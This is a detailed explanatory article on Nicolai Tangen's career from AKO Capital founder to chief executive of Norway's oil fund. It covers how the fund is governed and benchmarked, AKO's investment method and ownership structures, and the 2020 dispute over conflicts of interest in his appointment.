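# Nicolai Tangen: from founder of AKO Capital to head of Norway's oil fund

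## Education and early career, and how Norway's oil fund is run

Nicolai Tangen (born 1966) is a Norwegian investor and the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, that invests the country's oil fund. The fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, holds the Norwegian state's savings from oil and gas and is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Before he took the post on 1 September 2020, Tangen ran AKO Capital, a London hedge fund he founded in 2005. Hedge funds are lightly restricted investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, and they can bet on prices falling as well as rising.

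The move drew attention partly because he had no financial reason to make it. Institutional Investor put his new salary at $630,000 and cited a Sunday Times estimate that he was worth £550 million in 2020, more than a thousand times that salary. Tangen called the position his "dream job". Few Norwegians knew much about him. According to MoneyWeek's 2020 profile *Nicolai Tangen*, people outside finance knew him best as the owner of the world's largest private collection of modern Nordic art. The appointment set off a dispute over his ownership interests that lasted until August 2020.

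### Education

Tangen studied Russian at the Norwegian Armed Forces' School of Intelligence and Security (1989), according to *Nicolai Tangen*, the CV that Norges Bank, the central bank, published for his appointment. Institutional Investor describes the training as interrogation and translation for the intelligence service. He then went to the Norwegian School of Economics, which the CV omits, and later took an undergraduate degree in finance at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The CV dates that degree to 1991, while Institutional Investor places him in the class of 1992. According to the CV, he had lived in London for 28 years when Norges Bank hired him, so he moved there around 1992.

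His two master's degrees came much later, when his career was already under way. He finished the first, in art history at the Courtauld Institute of Art in London, in 2005, the year he founded AKO Capital. He completed the second, in social psychology at the London School of Economics, in 2017, while running a large investment firm. In a 2024 interview with Starling Insights, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *Nicolai Tangen and the New Visibility of Sovereign Wealth*, he called himself "a die-hard believer in lifelong learning" and said he was 36 and 50 when he decided to take the degrees. He also said the studies had a big impact on his work at Norges Bank because he had concentrated on topics relevant to management. That claim concerns running an organisation more than choosing investments.

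### Work as an analyst

Tangen learned to choose investments in his first two jobs. He began as an equity analyst at Cazenove & Co., a London stockbroker. In 1997 he moved to Egerton Capital, a London investment firm, where he was a senior analyst and partner until 2002.

An equity analyst estimates whether a company's shares are worth more or less than their current price. The analyst reads the accounts, questions the managers, talks to customers and competitors, and forecasts profits over the next few years, then uses the forecast to value the shares. If an analyst expects a company to earn 10 kroner per share, and similar companies trade at 15 times their profits, the share should be worth about 150 kroner. At a market price of 110 kroner, it looks cheap. But the price already reflects other investors' forecasts, so the analyst makes money only if their own forecast is more accurate.

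Analysts do similar work at brokers and investment firms. A broker such as Cazenove passes its analysts' views to clients, who decide whether to trade, while a firm like Egerton uses them in its own portfolio, so a bad forecast directly loses its investors' money. By 2020 Tangen had spent most of three decades on this kind of work, and Institutional Investor called him "a celebrated stock picker", though the fund he was about to run does rather little stock picking.

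### Where the oil fund's money comes from

The state transfers its entire net cash flow from oil and gas to the fund. Each year the government withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its other income. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Executive summary* of its March 2026 white paper sets out the guideline that withdrawals should follow the fund's expected return after inflation over time, and stay well below it in a normal year. The Ministry puts that return at 3 percent a year, or about 660 billion kroner on a fund of today's size. It expects transfers from the fund to pay for about 27 percent of the 2026 central government budget.

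NBIM's *The investments*, part of its report on the first half of 2026, describes a krone account that the Ministry holds at Norges Bank. When oil revenue exceeds what the budget uses, the state pays the difference into the account, and Norges Bank invests the money in its own name. When the budget uses more than the oil revenue, the difference is withdrawn. All of the investments are outside Norway to keep the Norwegian economy from overheating, as NBIM explains in *The fund* (2017).

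On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by Norway's public broadcaster, NRK. That is about $2.3 trillion, the figure in Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). Shortly before Tangen started, the fund held about $1.1 trillion. Most of the money came from investment returns rather than directly from oil. Between the first deposit in 1996 and the middle of 2026, the state paid in 6,285 billion kroner and took out 687 billion, while the investments earned 15,210 billion, about two thirds of the fund's value at that date. Most of the rest of the growth came from a weaker krone, which makes foreign assets worth more in Norwegian money.

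When Norges Bank appointed Tangen, the fund's target was 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds (tradable loans to governments and companies). The government had already chosen the higher proportion of shares. Siv Jensen, then finance minister, defended the plan by arguing that shares should return more than bonds, but conceded that "equities carry higher risks", the pensions magazine IPE reported. The 70/30 target took effect on 1 May 2019 and has not changed since, though the actual holdings vary around it. In the middle of 2026 the fund had 72.1 percent in shares, 25.8 percent in bonds, 1.6 percent in property owned outside the stock market and 0.5 percent in renewable energy infrastructure. It holds shares in about 7,100 companies, and on average it owns 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world.

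### Who decides what

Authority over the fund passes through four bodies. The Storting, Norway's parliament, passed the Government Pension Fund Act, which makes the Ministry of Finance formally responsible for the fund. The Ministry writes the mandate, which sets what Norges Bank may buy and how much risk it may take. It brings the most important choices, above all the share of the fund held in equities, to the Storting for endorsement.

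Norges Bank's Executive Board is responsible for carrying out the mandate. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework*, the board consists of the bank's governor, who chairs it, two deputy governors and six external members, all appointed by the government. In 2020 the governor was Øystein Olsen. The board sets tighter limits of its own, delegates daily management to NBIM and appoints NBIM's chief executive. According to NBIM's *Governance model*, the chief executive is responsible for carrying out the board's requirements, sets policies and delegates mandates to the managers below.

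The Supervisory Council is outside this chain. The Storting appoints its 15 members, who check whether Norges Bank follows its rules but do not choose investments. They also receive the outside auditor's findings. Ernst & Young addressed its review of the fund's accounts for the first half of 2026 to the Council, not to the board or NBIM's management.

Under this arrangement, NBIM decides which shares to buy and how to vote at shareholder meetings without asking the Ministry, which keeps politicians out of individual investments. The Ministry makes the decisions that matter most for the fund's return, though Norges Bank may offer advice, which the Ministry can accept or refuse. *The Government Pension Fund Global*, a 2026 Norges Bank letter on the investment strategy for bonds, recommended bringing the bond part of the index closer to the broad world market.

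### The benchmark index and tracking error

The Ministry expresses its strategy through a benchmark index, a list of shares and bonds with a weight for each. The fund must follow the index closely, and the Ministry judges NBIM's results against it. At the end of 2025, according to NBIM's *Benchmark index*, it held 7,397 companies in 44 countries and 19,193 bonds. A company's weight depends mainly on its market value, with adjustments by country. When share prices rise faster than bond prices, the equity share of the index grows past its 70 percent target. If it is more than 2 percentage points off target on the last trading day of a month, the rules require rebalancing, which means selling assets that have risen and buying those that have lagged. At the end of 2025 the equity share was 72.2 percent, just above the 72 percent threshold.

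NBIM may depart slightly from its benchmark index. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strategic Benchmark Index*, this freedom is meant to keep costs down and improve the fund's performance. Copying an index exactly can be expensive, since other traders know in advance which shares an index fund will have to buy.

The main limit on these departures uses a statistic called tracking error, or expected relative volatility. It measures how far the fund's yearly return is likely to land from the benchmark's. Formally it is the standard deviation of the difference between the two returns:

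tracking error = standard deviation of (fund's return − benchmark's return)

The Ministry caps it at 1.25 percentage points. According to NBIM's *Risk management*, this means the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's should exceed 1.25 points in only one year out of three. Suppose the benchmark returns 8 percent in a year and NBIM's choices neither raise nor lower the fund's return on average. The table shows the range in which the fund's return should then fall in two years out of three, and what the gap is worth on a fund of 22,014 billion kroner.

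| Tracking error | Fund's return in two years out of three | Gap in kroner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copy of the index) | 8 percent | none |
| 0.33 points (actual level, 30 June 2026) | 7.67 to 8.33 percent | up to 73 billion |
| 1.25 points (the Ministry's limit) | 6.75 to 9.25 percent | up to 275 billion |

A typical stock picker's portfolio would break the limit. If NBIM sold everything and bought 30 shares in equal amounts, its tracking error would be about 4.6 percentage points, more than three and a half times the cap. This assumes that each share's return differs from the benchmark's by about 25 points in a typical year and that these differences are independent. Some of them then cancel out, and the tracking error is 25 divided by the square root of 30.

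NBIM could in theory put about 27 percent of the fund into those 30 shares and copy the index with the rest, since 27 percent of 4.6 is roughly 1.25. But the stake in each company would come to about $21 billion, and the Ministry does not let the fund hold more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company. Each of the 30 would therefore have to be worth more than $200 billion, which rules out nearly all of the companies in the index. The Executive Board also requires at least 60 percent of the equity portfolio to overlap with the benchmark. In June 2026 the overlap was 88.3 percent.

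So NBIM uses only about a quarter of its freedom to deviate from the benchmark. The Ministry raised the cap on tracking error from 1 point to 1.25 in 2016, as IPE reports, and has kept it there since. Not all of the deviation comes from picking shares. In its mandate for a recent review of NBIM's management, the Ministry wrote that property and unlisted infrastructure had contributed most to it in recent years. NBIM calculates tracking error from past price movements, so a few calm years can make a portfolio look safer than it is. For that reason the Executive Board also limits expected shortfall, the average amount by which the fund would trail the benchmark in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. The limit is 3.75 points a year, and expected shortfall was 0.93 in June 2026.

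Under these rules, a chief executive may have little effect on the fund's performance. Sony Kapoor, who heads the think tank Re-Define, told Institutional Investor in 2020 that the difference between a good and a bad job at NBIM "is not really noticeable in terms of performance". Figures from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance largely support him. The *Executive summary* of its 2025 white paper attributes more than 99 percent of the variation in the fund's return to the benchmark. The 2026 paper attributes about 97 percent of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark.

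I would be wrong, though, to treat the remaining 3 percent as nothing.

Trond Døskeland and Andre Wattø Sjuve of the Norwegian School of Economics, who reviewed NBIM's work for the Ministry, estimate that its departures from the benchmark added just over 600 billion kroner between 1998 and 2024, and more than 400 billion after management costs. On a fund this large, a tenth of a percentage point of extra return is worth about 22 billion kroner a year. Kapoor is right about the percentages, but the sums in kroner are large. Several hundred people contributed to them over 27 years, and nobody can say how much was due to whoever led NBIM at the time.

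BI Norwegian Business School's *The economic objectives of the “Oil Fund”* (2020) argued that press coverage of Tangen's conferences and tax arrangements distracted from more basic concerns about the fund's strategy. A chief executive who wants a different strategy has to persuade the Ministry and the Storting. Tangen's predecessor, Yngve Slyngstad, called repeatedly during his 12 years in the post for permission to invest in private equity, meaning companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, but never got it.

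## AKO Capital, the hedge fund he founded in 2005

Tangen started AKO Capital in London in April 2005 with Gorm Thomassen, who had also trained in languages and interrogation with Norway's intelligence service. Their main fund opened that October. AKO concentrated on European shares until 2013, when it added funds that invest worldwide, according to AKO Capital's *About us*. Its clients were mostly institutions such as university endowments, charitable foundations and sovereign wealth funds, along with family offices, which manage rich families' money.

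About ten years after its founding, AKO Capital managed $10 billion, according to Harriman House, which published the firm's book on investing. By 2020 the firm had about 70 employees, but sources differ on how much it managed. Institutional Investor reported $16.4 billion in March, the CV that Norges Bank published gave $17 billion, and Institutional Investor's *Norges Bank Reveals Plans to Solve CEO Debacle* gave $18.1 billion later that year. Share prices fell sharply in March 2020 and then recovered, which may explain part of the difference.

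Much of AKO's money was in long-only funds, which buy shares and never bet against them, although people usually call the firm a hedge fund. In a letter to its Supervisory Council, Norges Bank (2020) listed Tangen's holdings in AKO's funds and what percentage of each fund they made up. Those figures imply that on 1 April 2020 the European long-only fund was worth about $5.6 billion and the original fund, which could also bet on falling prices, about $4.1 billion.

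### What AKO meant by quality

*Quality Investing* (Harriman House, 2016), by AKO portfolio managers Torkell Eide and Patrick Hargreaves and the law professor Lawrence Cunningham, explains how the firm chose shares. The book began as a handbook for new employees.

AKO defines a "quality" company as one that reliably brings in cash, earns a high return on its capital and has room to grow. The return on capital largely determines how fast profits can rise. A company that reinvests half of its profit at the same rate of return grows by about 10 percent a year if it earns 20 percent on its capital, but by 4 percent if it earns 8 percent.

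Finance theory predicts that competitors will copy whatever is profitable until exceptional returns fall back to average, which economists call mean reversion. AKO bet that some companies resist this for longer than the market expects. A passage quoted in IBTB's *Author interview* with Cunningham suggests that the market underprices these companies because many investors have incentives to focus on the short term, assume that mean reversion applies to every company, and underestimate how far a good company's profits can rise.

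Suppose two companies each earn 10 kroner per share. Investors pay 15 times profits for the ordinary one and 20 times for the quality one. Ten years later both trade at 15 times profits, so the quality company has lost its whole premium. The table leaves out dividends.

| Company | Bought at | Profit per share after ten years | Price after ten years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, grows 4 percent a year | 150 | 14.8 | 222 | 48 percent |
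| Quality, grows 10 percent a year throughout | 200 | 25.9 | 389 | 95 percent |
| Quality, but growth drops to 4 percent after three years | 200 | 17.5 | 263 | 31 percent |

The quality company is a much better purchase if its growth lasts, even if its shares lose their premium, but the ordinary company is better if that growth fades after three years. The method therefore depends on judging how long a company can stay exceptional and on holding the shares long enough to benefit, since an investor who sells after a year or two gets little of the growth.

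It also depends on the price. A buyer who pays 30 times profits would gain only 30 percent even after ten years of 10 percent growth. The book is a guide to how the firm invests, so it is a large omission that it gives no method for deciding when a good company has become too expensive, as a review on the Harriman House press page complains.

### The case of Geberit

One of the book's cases is Geberit, a Swiss maker of toilets, cisterns and pipes. It illustrates what the book calls a "friendly middleman", an expert, in this case the plumber, who in effect sells the product to the final customer.

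Most homeowners have no opinion about the cistern behind their bathroom wall and accept what the plumber recommends. The plumber has good reason to pick a familiar, reliable brand, since a leak could mean coming back to break open the tiles, and the homeowner pays for the parts. A rival with a cheaper cistern would have to win over thousands of plumbers who gain little from the lower price. Geberit can therefore charge more for its cisterns without losing many sales, which keeps its return on capital high. Opticians play a similar role for Luxottica, which makes spectacles.

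Other patterns in the book include recurring revenue, the power to raise prices and a strong company culture. The book describes looking for companies that combined several of them, because a competitor would have to overcome all of them at once.

But Geberit had already succeeded when it was chosen as an example, and cases picked in hindsight cannot show how often the same reasoning fails. IBTB put a version of this objection to Cunningham, that quality investing replaces the question of which shares to buy with that of how to recognise great companies in advance. He replied that the patterns help, and that whether a company's advantage is growing or shrinking probably matters more than how large the advantage is now. Investors would still have to forecast how that advantage will change.

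The interviewer also asked whether so many investors now look for quality that shares in good companies are no longer underpriced. Cunningham thought smart investors could still find features others had missed, such as a company's culture or the kind of shareholders it has. If he is right, the book's checklist becomes less useful as more people read it.

### Research, written reasons and short selling

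AKO had conventional analysts, who did the kind of work Tangen had done at Cazenove and Egerton, and separate teams for forensic accounting, behavioural analysis and market research. Forensic accountants look for signs that reported profits are misleading, such as sales that never turn into cash. Behavioural analysts study how executives talk and answer questions, and market researchers find out what customers think of a product. The firm could therefore check a chief executive's account of the business against other evidence.

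Tangen liked to challenge his portfolio managers, and he required them to write down the reason for each decision so that they could review it later. Suppose a manager buys a share because she expects the company to raise its prices, but the share gains 30 percent because a competitor makes a takeover bid. Her analysis was wrong, but without a written reason, she could easily remember it as right. Any single result may be luck, so a record like this becomes useful only after many decisions.

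A fund can use the same research to find companies to bet against. To "short" a share, a fund borrows it and sells it, then buys it back later and returns it to the lender. If the price has fallen, the fund keeps the difference.

A long/short fund buys some shares and shorts others. Suppose it buys 100 kroner of a strong company and shorts 50 kroner of a weak one. If the market falls and the strong company drops 10 percent while the weak one drops 30, the fund loses 10 kroner on the purchase and gains 15 on the short. If the market rises and the strong company gains 20 percent while the weak one gains 10, the fund makes 20 kroner on the purchase and loses 5 on the short. It profits both times because it judged the two companies correctly. But the potential loss on a short is unlimited, while the gain is capped because a share can't fall below zero. If the weak company's share price tripled,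 the fund would lose 100 kroner on its 50-kroner short.

### Returns

The best-known figure for AKO's performance, from the review that Harriman House posted, is a return of 9.4 percent a year over roughly the first decade, against 3.9 percent for European shares. At those rates, 100 invested for ten years grows to about 246 with AKO and 147 in the market, so AKO's gain is about three times the market's. This fits press profiles from 2020, which credited the main fund with three times the market's return since October 2005.

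None of these figures is clearly independent of AKO. The review does not identify the fund or specify whether the 9.4 percent is before or after fees. It also credits the whole decade to Eide and Hargreaves, although AKO Capital states that Hargreaves joined in 2011 and Eide returned in 2013 after four years elsewhere. Tangen was chief investment officer as well as chief executive, so he has a better claim to credit for the early years.

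AKO charged its funds a management fee based on their size and a performance fee based on their returns. Tangen expected his share of the firm's profit for the year to February 2020 to be about £225 million, according to a letter from his lawyers that Norges Bank published. His share was roughly 70 percent, so the whole profit would be about £320 million, or some 2.4 percent of the money AKO managed. If the 9.4 percent return was before fees, and fees took 2.4 points every year, an investor's 100 would have grown to about 197, still well ahead of the market.

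Hargreaves became chief executive when Tangen left, and Thomassen became chief investment officer. By 2024 AKO managed $23.1 billion, about a third more than in 2020. The increase is a poor measure of how well they invested, because clients add and withdraw money and share prices generally rose over those years.

### The insider dealing case

In the summer of 2009 Anjam Ahmad, a trader at AKO, told his friend Rupinder Sidhu, a management consultant, which shares the firm was about to buy and sell. A large order from a fund tends to move the price, so Ahmad held back Tangen's orders while Sidhu placed his own bets. Sidhu made about £524,000.

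Ahmad had left AKO by the time the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, charged him. He pleaded guilty in June 2010 to insider dealing in 18 shares. He was fined £50,000 and avoided prison by agreeing to help the investigation. A jury convicted Sidhu in December 2011. The authorities did not accuse AKO of wrongdoing, and the firm gave evidence for the prosecution.

### Ownership and offshore structures

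AKO Capital is a partnership, and in early 2020 Tangen controlled it. He held 95 of its 137 votes himself. Another 12 belonged to a British company that the AKO Trust owned through holding companies in Jersey and the British Virgin Islands. Tangen had set up the trust in Jersey in 2002, with himself and his family as the main beneficiaries. Together this gave him 107 votes, or about 78 percent. (Some of the documents that Norges Bank published count 136 votes in total, which hardly changes the result.)

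The partnership divided its votes, its yearly profit and the proceeds of any future sale in very different ways:

| Holder | Votes | Yearly profit | Profit from selling the firm's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangen personally | 95 | 66 to 70 percent | 25 percent |
| The AKO Trust's company | 12 | £20,248 in the year to February 2019 | 75 percent |
| Other partners | 30 | nearly all the rest | none |

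The trust therefore had few votes in AKO and almost no income from it. It would have received most of the money from a sale, but no such sale had taken place.

Most of AKO's funds were registered in the Cayman Islands, and two were in Ireland. AKO told Norges Bank that this was typical for such funds managed from Britain. The usual argument for the arrangement is that the Cayman Islands do not tax the fund, so investors from many countries can pool their money and pay tax only at home. The Executive Board added that the British regulator supervised AKO and that Norway had agreements with both Jersey and the Cayman Islands to exchange tax information. It conceded that tax havens could be problematic, and they became a major issue in the dispute over Tangen's appointment.

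The argument about pooling is stronger for the funds than for the trust, because the funds had outside investors, while the trust held money that came only from Tangen. The trust's holding company had assets of more than £102 million at the end of 2019. According to his lawyers, the trust's beneficiaries had received little or nothing in recent years.

Tangen's yearly profit from AKO was taxable in Britain, at a top income tax rate of 45 percent plus 2 percent in national insurance. He reduced the income tax by giving fund shares to charity. In the year to February 2020 he gave about £150 million, which could have saved him up to £67.5 million in tax at the 45 percent rate.

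### The dispute over deferred pay

From December 2011 to February 2014, AKO ran a plan that deferred some of its partners' pay. AKO described the plan as a way to keep and motivate them. The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), disputed how the firm and its partners had treated the plan for tax. In January 2019, Tangen paid HMRC the full amount he might owe, to be held until the case was settled. The payment limited his financial risk and was not an admission that HMRC was right.

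In April 2020 Tangen told the Norwegian newspaper VG that it was "a so-called 'deferred payment scheme'" of a kind that most firms in the industry had set up, according to Institutional Investor's *Why Did a Hedge Fund Manager Worth 700 Million*. HMRC would not comment or confirm that the case existed. The case was still open that month, and no outcome has become public.

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled on another firm's scheme. HFFX, a currency trading firm, had passed profits through a corporate partner and paid them out later at lower tax rates. The court found that the deferred profits fell outside the rules on partnership income, but that the individual partners still had to pay tax, according to Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v HFFX LLP*. AKO had also set up a company as part of its plan, but AKO was not a party to the case, and its result would depend on how its plan worked.

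### The AKO Foundation

Tangen set up the AKO Foundation, a British charity, in February 2013 to support education, the arts and work on climate change. Nearly all of its money came from him. He gave it shares in AKO's main fund, and the foundation cashed them in when it needed money for grants.

In 2019 the AKO Foundation received almost £50 million and spent more than £27 million on charitable work, according to figures that Norges Bank published. It ended the year with net assets of over £120 million. Tangen then gave it about £150 million, more than doubling its assets.

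Two AKO partners, David Woodburn and Nicola Staples, had the power to appoint the AKO Foundation's trustees, and Tangen was a trustee himself until he prepared to join NBIM. Under the settlement of August 2020, set out in Norges Bank's *Summary of Undertakings by AKO Foundation in respect of Nicolai Tangen*, he agreed to transfer his entire interest in AKO Capital to the foundation. The foundation would then own a large part of the firm that managed much of its money.

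## The 2020 appointment and the dispute over his ownership interests

In the autumn of 2019 Yngve Slyngstad announced that he would step down as head of NBIM. Norges Bank took about four months to choose Tangen as his successor and five more to settle the dispute that followed. The dispute was mostly about a condition the Executive Board had accepted before it hired Tangen, which let him keep a large stake in AKO Capital while he ran the oil fund.

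### How the bank chose him

Norges Bank hired the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, which began in December with about 200 names. On 9 January 2020 the Executive Board appointed a hiring committee made up of Governor Øystein Olsen, Deputy Governor Egil Matsen and board member Kristine Ryssdal. Norges Bank told its Supervisory Council in April that the committee went through a list of 41 names on 23 January. Ryssdal then withdrew because she thought she might have a conflict of interest, and another board member, Karen Helene Ulltveit-Moe, replaced her.

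The list shrank to 26 names and then to 18, whom the recruiters interviewed. The committee met seven of them on 11 and 12 February. Two finalists went through long interviews led by a psychologist, solved a written case and met the committee again in early March. On 5 March the board unanimously made Tangen its preferred candidate, subject to security clearance and references. It voted to offer him the job on 24 March and presented him publicly two days later.

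Tangen's name came as a surprise partly because it was missing from the published list of applicants. Norwegian public bodies must draw up such a list when the application deadline passes. Norges Bank published its list on 25 February, with eight applicants, one of them anonymous. By then Tangen had already had his first interview with the committee, but he had not applied because the recruiters had approached him. The bank added him to the list only on 23 March.

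The board conceded that this was too late and that he should probably have been on the list from about 5 March. It also argued that he would have asked for anonymity, so the public would have learned only that there was one more male candidate. That is probably true, but a list of applicants is of little use if the bank is interviewing people who are not on it.

### The terms he brought with him

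Tangen's London lawyers, Taylor Wessing, had set out his position in a letter of 20 February. He was ready to leave every post at AKO, accept whatever information barriers NBIM required and give his whole share of AKO's profit to the AKO Foundation while he held the job. He did not offer to give up his ownership of AKO Capital. He put his net worth, including the family trust in Jersey, at more than £700 million and accepted that Norway might charge wealth tax on all of it, which the lawyers thought could exceed £6 million a year.

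Income tax was the harder problem, because Britain gave him tax relief on charitable donations and Norway would not. If he counted as a Norwegian resident under the two countries' tax treaty, Norway would deduct only the British tax he had actually paid. The more his gifts reduced his British tax, the more he would owe in Norway on money he had already given away. Tangen told his lawyers that this would make it very difficult to accept the job. By June the Norwegian tax authority had issued a binding advance ruling, which the bank published, according to a Supervisory Council report to the Storting (Norges Banks representantskap, 2020).

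### The Wharton seminar

In November 2019 Tangen hosted a seminar called "Back to University" at Wharton, his old business school. About 150 guests came, including Slyngstad. Norges Bank had started looking for a recruiter on 31 October, so Slyngstad's job was already coming vacant.

Slyngstad took part in a panel with Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England. He had planned this in 2018, before he resigned, and had told Olsen about it. AKO Capital, the host, paid for his hotel, meals and entertainment, as it did for other guests. It also paid for his flight home on a private plane. The hotel bill was within NBIM's travel limits. The bank's staff would normally have taken a train to the airport and a scheduled flight, but the private plane saved him a working day.

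Norges Bank's ethical principles generally require the bank to pay for travel and seminars. The Executive Board concluded that Slyngstad had not broken the wording, which leaves room for exceptions, but that he should have avoided this one to protect the bank's reputation. Slyngstad publicly admitted poor judgement, and Norges Bank decided to pay the costs itself. The Supervisory Council (Norges Banks representantskap) wanted a clearer answer on whether he had broken the rules. Its letter of 11 May, *Oppfølging etter svar 29. april 2020 fra Norges Banks hovedstyre* (2020), argued that the bank should pay for whatever is valuable to it.

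The seminar also raised the suspicion that Slyngstad had helped Tangen, its host, get the job. The board stated that Slyngstad did not know at the time of the seminar that Tangen was a candidate, which is consistent with the recruiters starting their search in December, after the seminar. It said the two had mostly been in touch about talks and lectures since Tangen spoke at a research conference at Norges Bank in August 2016. The bank published their emails, which can't show what the two said in person, but Slyngstad was not on the hiring committee.

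The references are a weaker point in the bank's account. The recruiters spoke to 11 people about Tangen, and seven of them had been at the seminar. Only one mentioned it, because the recruiters did not ask. Tangen had told the committee on 12 February that he had arranged a seminar at Wharton, but not who came. The recruiters had found some of the references without his knowledge, and most knew him only professionally. Still, if the bank wanted independent opinions of him, it should have known which references had recently been his guests.

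### The settlement of May 2020

Olsen and Tangen signed the contract on 27 May, and the bank presented it the next day. Norges Bank's *Memo on the appointment of Nicolai Tangen as NBIM’s CEO* (2020) describes an arrangement under which he remained an owner of AKO but no longer controlled it.

Tangen's interests in AKO went into a new British partnership, DSHN Philanthropy, and his share of the votes in AKO was to fall from about 78 percent to 43 percent. Erik Keiserud, a lawyer without close ties to him, received full power over Tangen's votes in DSHN and had to ensure that most of its board members were independent. That board would cast DSHN's votes in AKO.

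| Possible conflict | What the settlement did |
|---|---|
| Tangen could steer AKO while running NBIM | He left all his AKO posts, and Keiserud took over his votes in DSHN |
| He could gain from AKO's profits while in office | His profit share would fall in two steps from about 66 to 46 percent, and all dividends would go to the AKO Foundation |
| He could make decisions at NBIM that helped his own investments | Gabler, a Norwegian investment manager, took charge of his holdings in AKO's funds; he would sell or donate other funds |
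| Information could pass between AKO and NBIM | Both sides promised not to exchange it, and NBIM staff could have no commercial contact with AKO staff |
| Free management by AKO could count as a gift | He would pay the same management fee as outside investors |
| He could take inside knowledge back to AKO | He had to wait six months after leaving NBIM before working for AKO |

The plan in April had been to freeze his holdings in AKO's funds while he led NBIM, so he would have known exactly what he owned. Norges Bank's *Ansettelse av Nicolai Tangen som daglig leder av NBIM* (2020) calls the Gabler arrangement a "blind trust" model, in which Gabler could move the money to other funds and another lawyer, Haakon Blaauw, would receive Gabler's reports and keep them from Tangen. The arrangement would become blind only gradually, because Tangen knew everything in the portfolio on the first day.

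The least obvious risk was that regulators might treat the oil fund and AKO as one investor. Regulators in many countries add two investors' shareholdings together if the same person controls both or if the investors act in concert. Suppose the oil fund owns 4 percent of a company and AKO owns 2 percent, and the law requires anyone with 5 percent to report it. Neither has to report its stake separately, but a regulator that combines them would count 6 percent. The oil fund would then have broken the rule without knowing it, since NBIM is not supposed to know what AKO holds.

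Similar limits apply to the ownership of regulated companies such as banks, and an investor whose combined stake is large enough can be required to bid for the whole company. A forced bid was unlikely, because the threshold in Britain and France is about 30 percent, three times the oil fund's own voting limit.

The law firm Allen & Overy reviewed the rules in Britain, France and the United States for Norges Bank. In all three countries, the rules depended on whether Tangen controlled AKO or NBIM, formally or informally. Reducing his votes to below half removed his formal control. But someone with 43 percent of the votes can often get his way when many smaller partners share the rest, and two other partners with close ties to Tangen brought the figure to 45 percent. Handing his votes to Keiserud was meant to deal with this influence. The board considered the risk "substantially reduced".

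### What the Supervisory Council found

The Supervisory Council sent the board 26 questions on 23 April and received answers six days later. In its letter of 11 May, the council called it unfortunate that the bank had hired Tangen before resolving his conflicts of interest. Norges Bank (2020) replied the same day that it could not put specific solutions in place until after the hiring, because it had to keep the process confidential and could not negotiate with AKO before making a decision.

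This explains why the details had to wait. But the board had already decided the main question, whether he could remain an owner, and could have announced its decision in March. Waiting also weakened the board's position, since it could hardly withdraw the offer after presenting him to the country.

The Council wanted the bank to eliminate the risk of conflicts of interest, but decided that the May settlement only reduced it. On 11 June it took the unusual step of reporting to the Storting outside its annual report. At a hearing before the finance committee on 10 August, the Council's chair, Julie Brodtkorb, described "a breach of guidelines, regulations and laws", in European Pensions' translation (*NBIM revises Nicolai Tangen’s terms following conflict of interest concerns*). The Storting's transcript of the hearing, *Referat fra åpen høring i finanskomiteen* (2020), shows that the evidence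 for these breaches varied.

The late entry on the list of applicants broke the freedom of information law, and the board had largely admitted this. The Council also found that the bank had not followed its own guidelines on open recruitment.

Brodtkorb's second charge concerned the bank's ethical principles. Section 9 bars employees from having ownership interests that conflict, or may appear to conflict, with their work. The bank may grant an exemption if the interest gives no cause for concern. The board thought the contract already complied, so it had not granted one. Norges Bank knew of no other employee with permission to own a sizeable part of a fund management company.

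Brodtkorb's third charge was that the bank had broken the Central Bank Act if Olsen had not told the Ministry of Finance that Tangen would remain AKO's main owner. The Act requires the bank to inform the Ministry of important matters. Olsen had discussed Tangen, including his tax position, with the Ministry, and spoke to the finance minister on 23 March. Brodtkorb had seen no sign that he mentioned the ownership, but this does not prove the charge, because she acknowledged that the Council had never asked him directly.

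All these findings concern Norges Bank. Brodtkorb declined to say whether Tangen was the right choice, and the Council had not discussed his tax dispute in Britain, because it oversees the bank and not its individual employees.

The committee asked her for examples of remaining conflicts of interest. She replied that NBIM used 70 to 80 outside investment managers, which competed directly with AKO, and asked whether Tangen could help choose them. She also asked whether NBIM could buy blocks of shares from AKO. She then pointed to the AKO Foundation, which had given large sums to Wharton and the London School of Economics. Norges Bank and the Ministry used both schools as outside reviewers of the oil fund.

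The foundation was also a gap in the information barriers. David Woodburn was a trustee of the foundation and a board member of DSHN, so he would learn about AKO's funds and had close ties to Tangen. At about 9:30 on the evening before the hearing, the bank sent Brodtkorb a promise by Woodburn, dated 25 June, not to pass on such information.

### Olsen's defence

Olsen (2020), in *Introductory statement by Governor Øystein Olsen at the hearing*, told the committee that Tangen had clearly stood out among several strong candidates and that the bank had never demanded that he leave AKO entirely. Olsen said he understood why a supervisory body would want to remove all risk, but argued that a responsible board has to weigh different risks against what the organisation is trying to achieve. In his view, the contract had eliminated the conflict between Tangen's ownership and his job "for all practical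 purposes".

Brodtkorb responded that in May the board had written only that the settlement limited possible conflicts of interest, but by July it was calling them practically eliminated, citing the same May review.

Olsen's argument about weighing risks is reasonable as a way to run an organisation, since a board that rejects every candidate with complicated finances will miss some good ones. But it is hard to reconcile with the bank's own rule, because section 9 covers even interests that only appear to conflict. Keiserud and Gabler could keep Tangen from influencing AKO, but he still owned a large part of it. If the board thought he was worth an exception, it could have considered granting one openly and defending it, but it maintained that he needed none.

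The board had expected Tangen's wealth to attract some attention. But Olsen admitted to the committee that "we did not foresee this whole storm", according to AMWatch's *"We did not foresee the storm," says Governor of Norway's Central Bank*.

### Tax havens

NBIM asks the companies it invests in to be open about tax. AKO had funds in the Cayman Islands, and whether these were an embarrassment for NBIM's new chief executive depended on one's view of tax havens.

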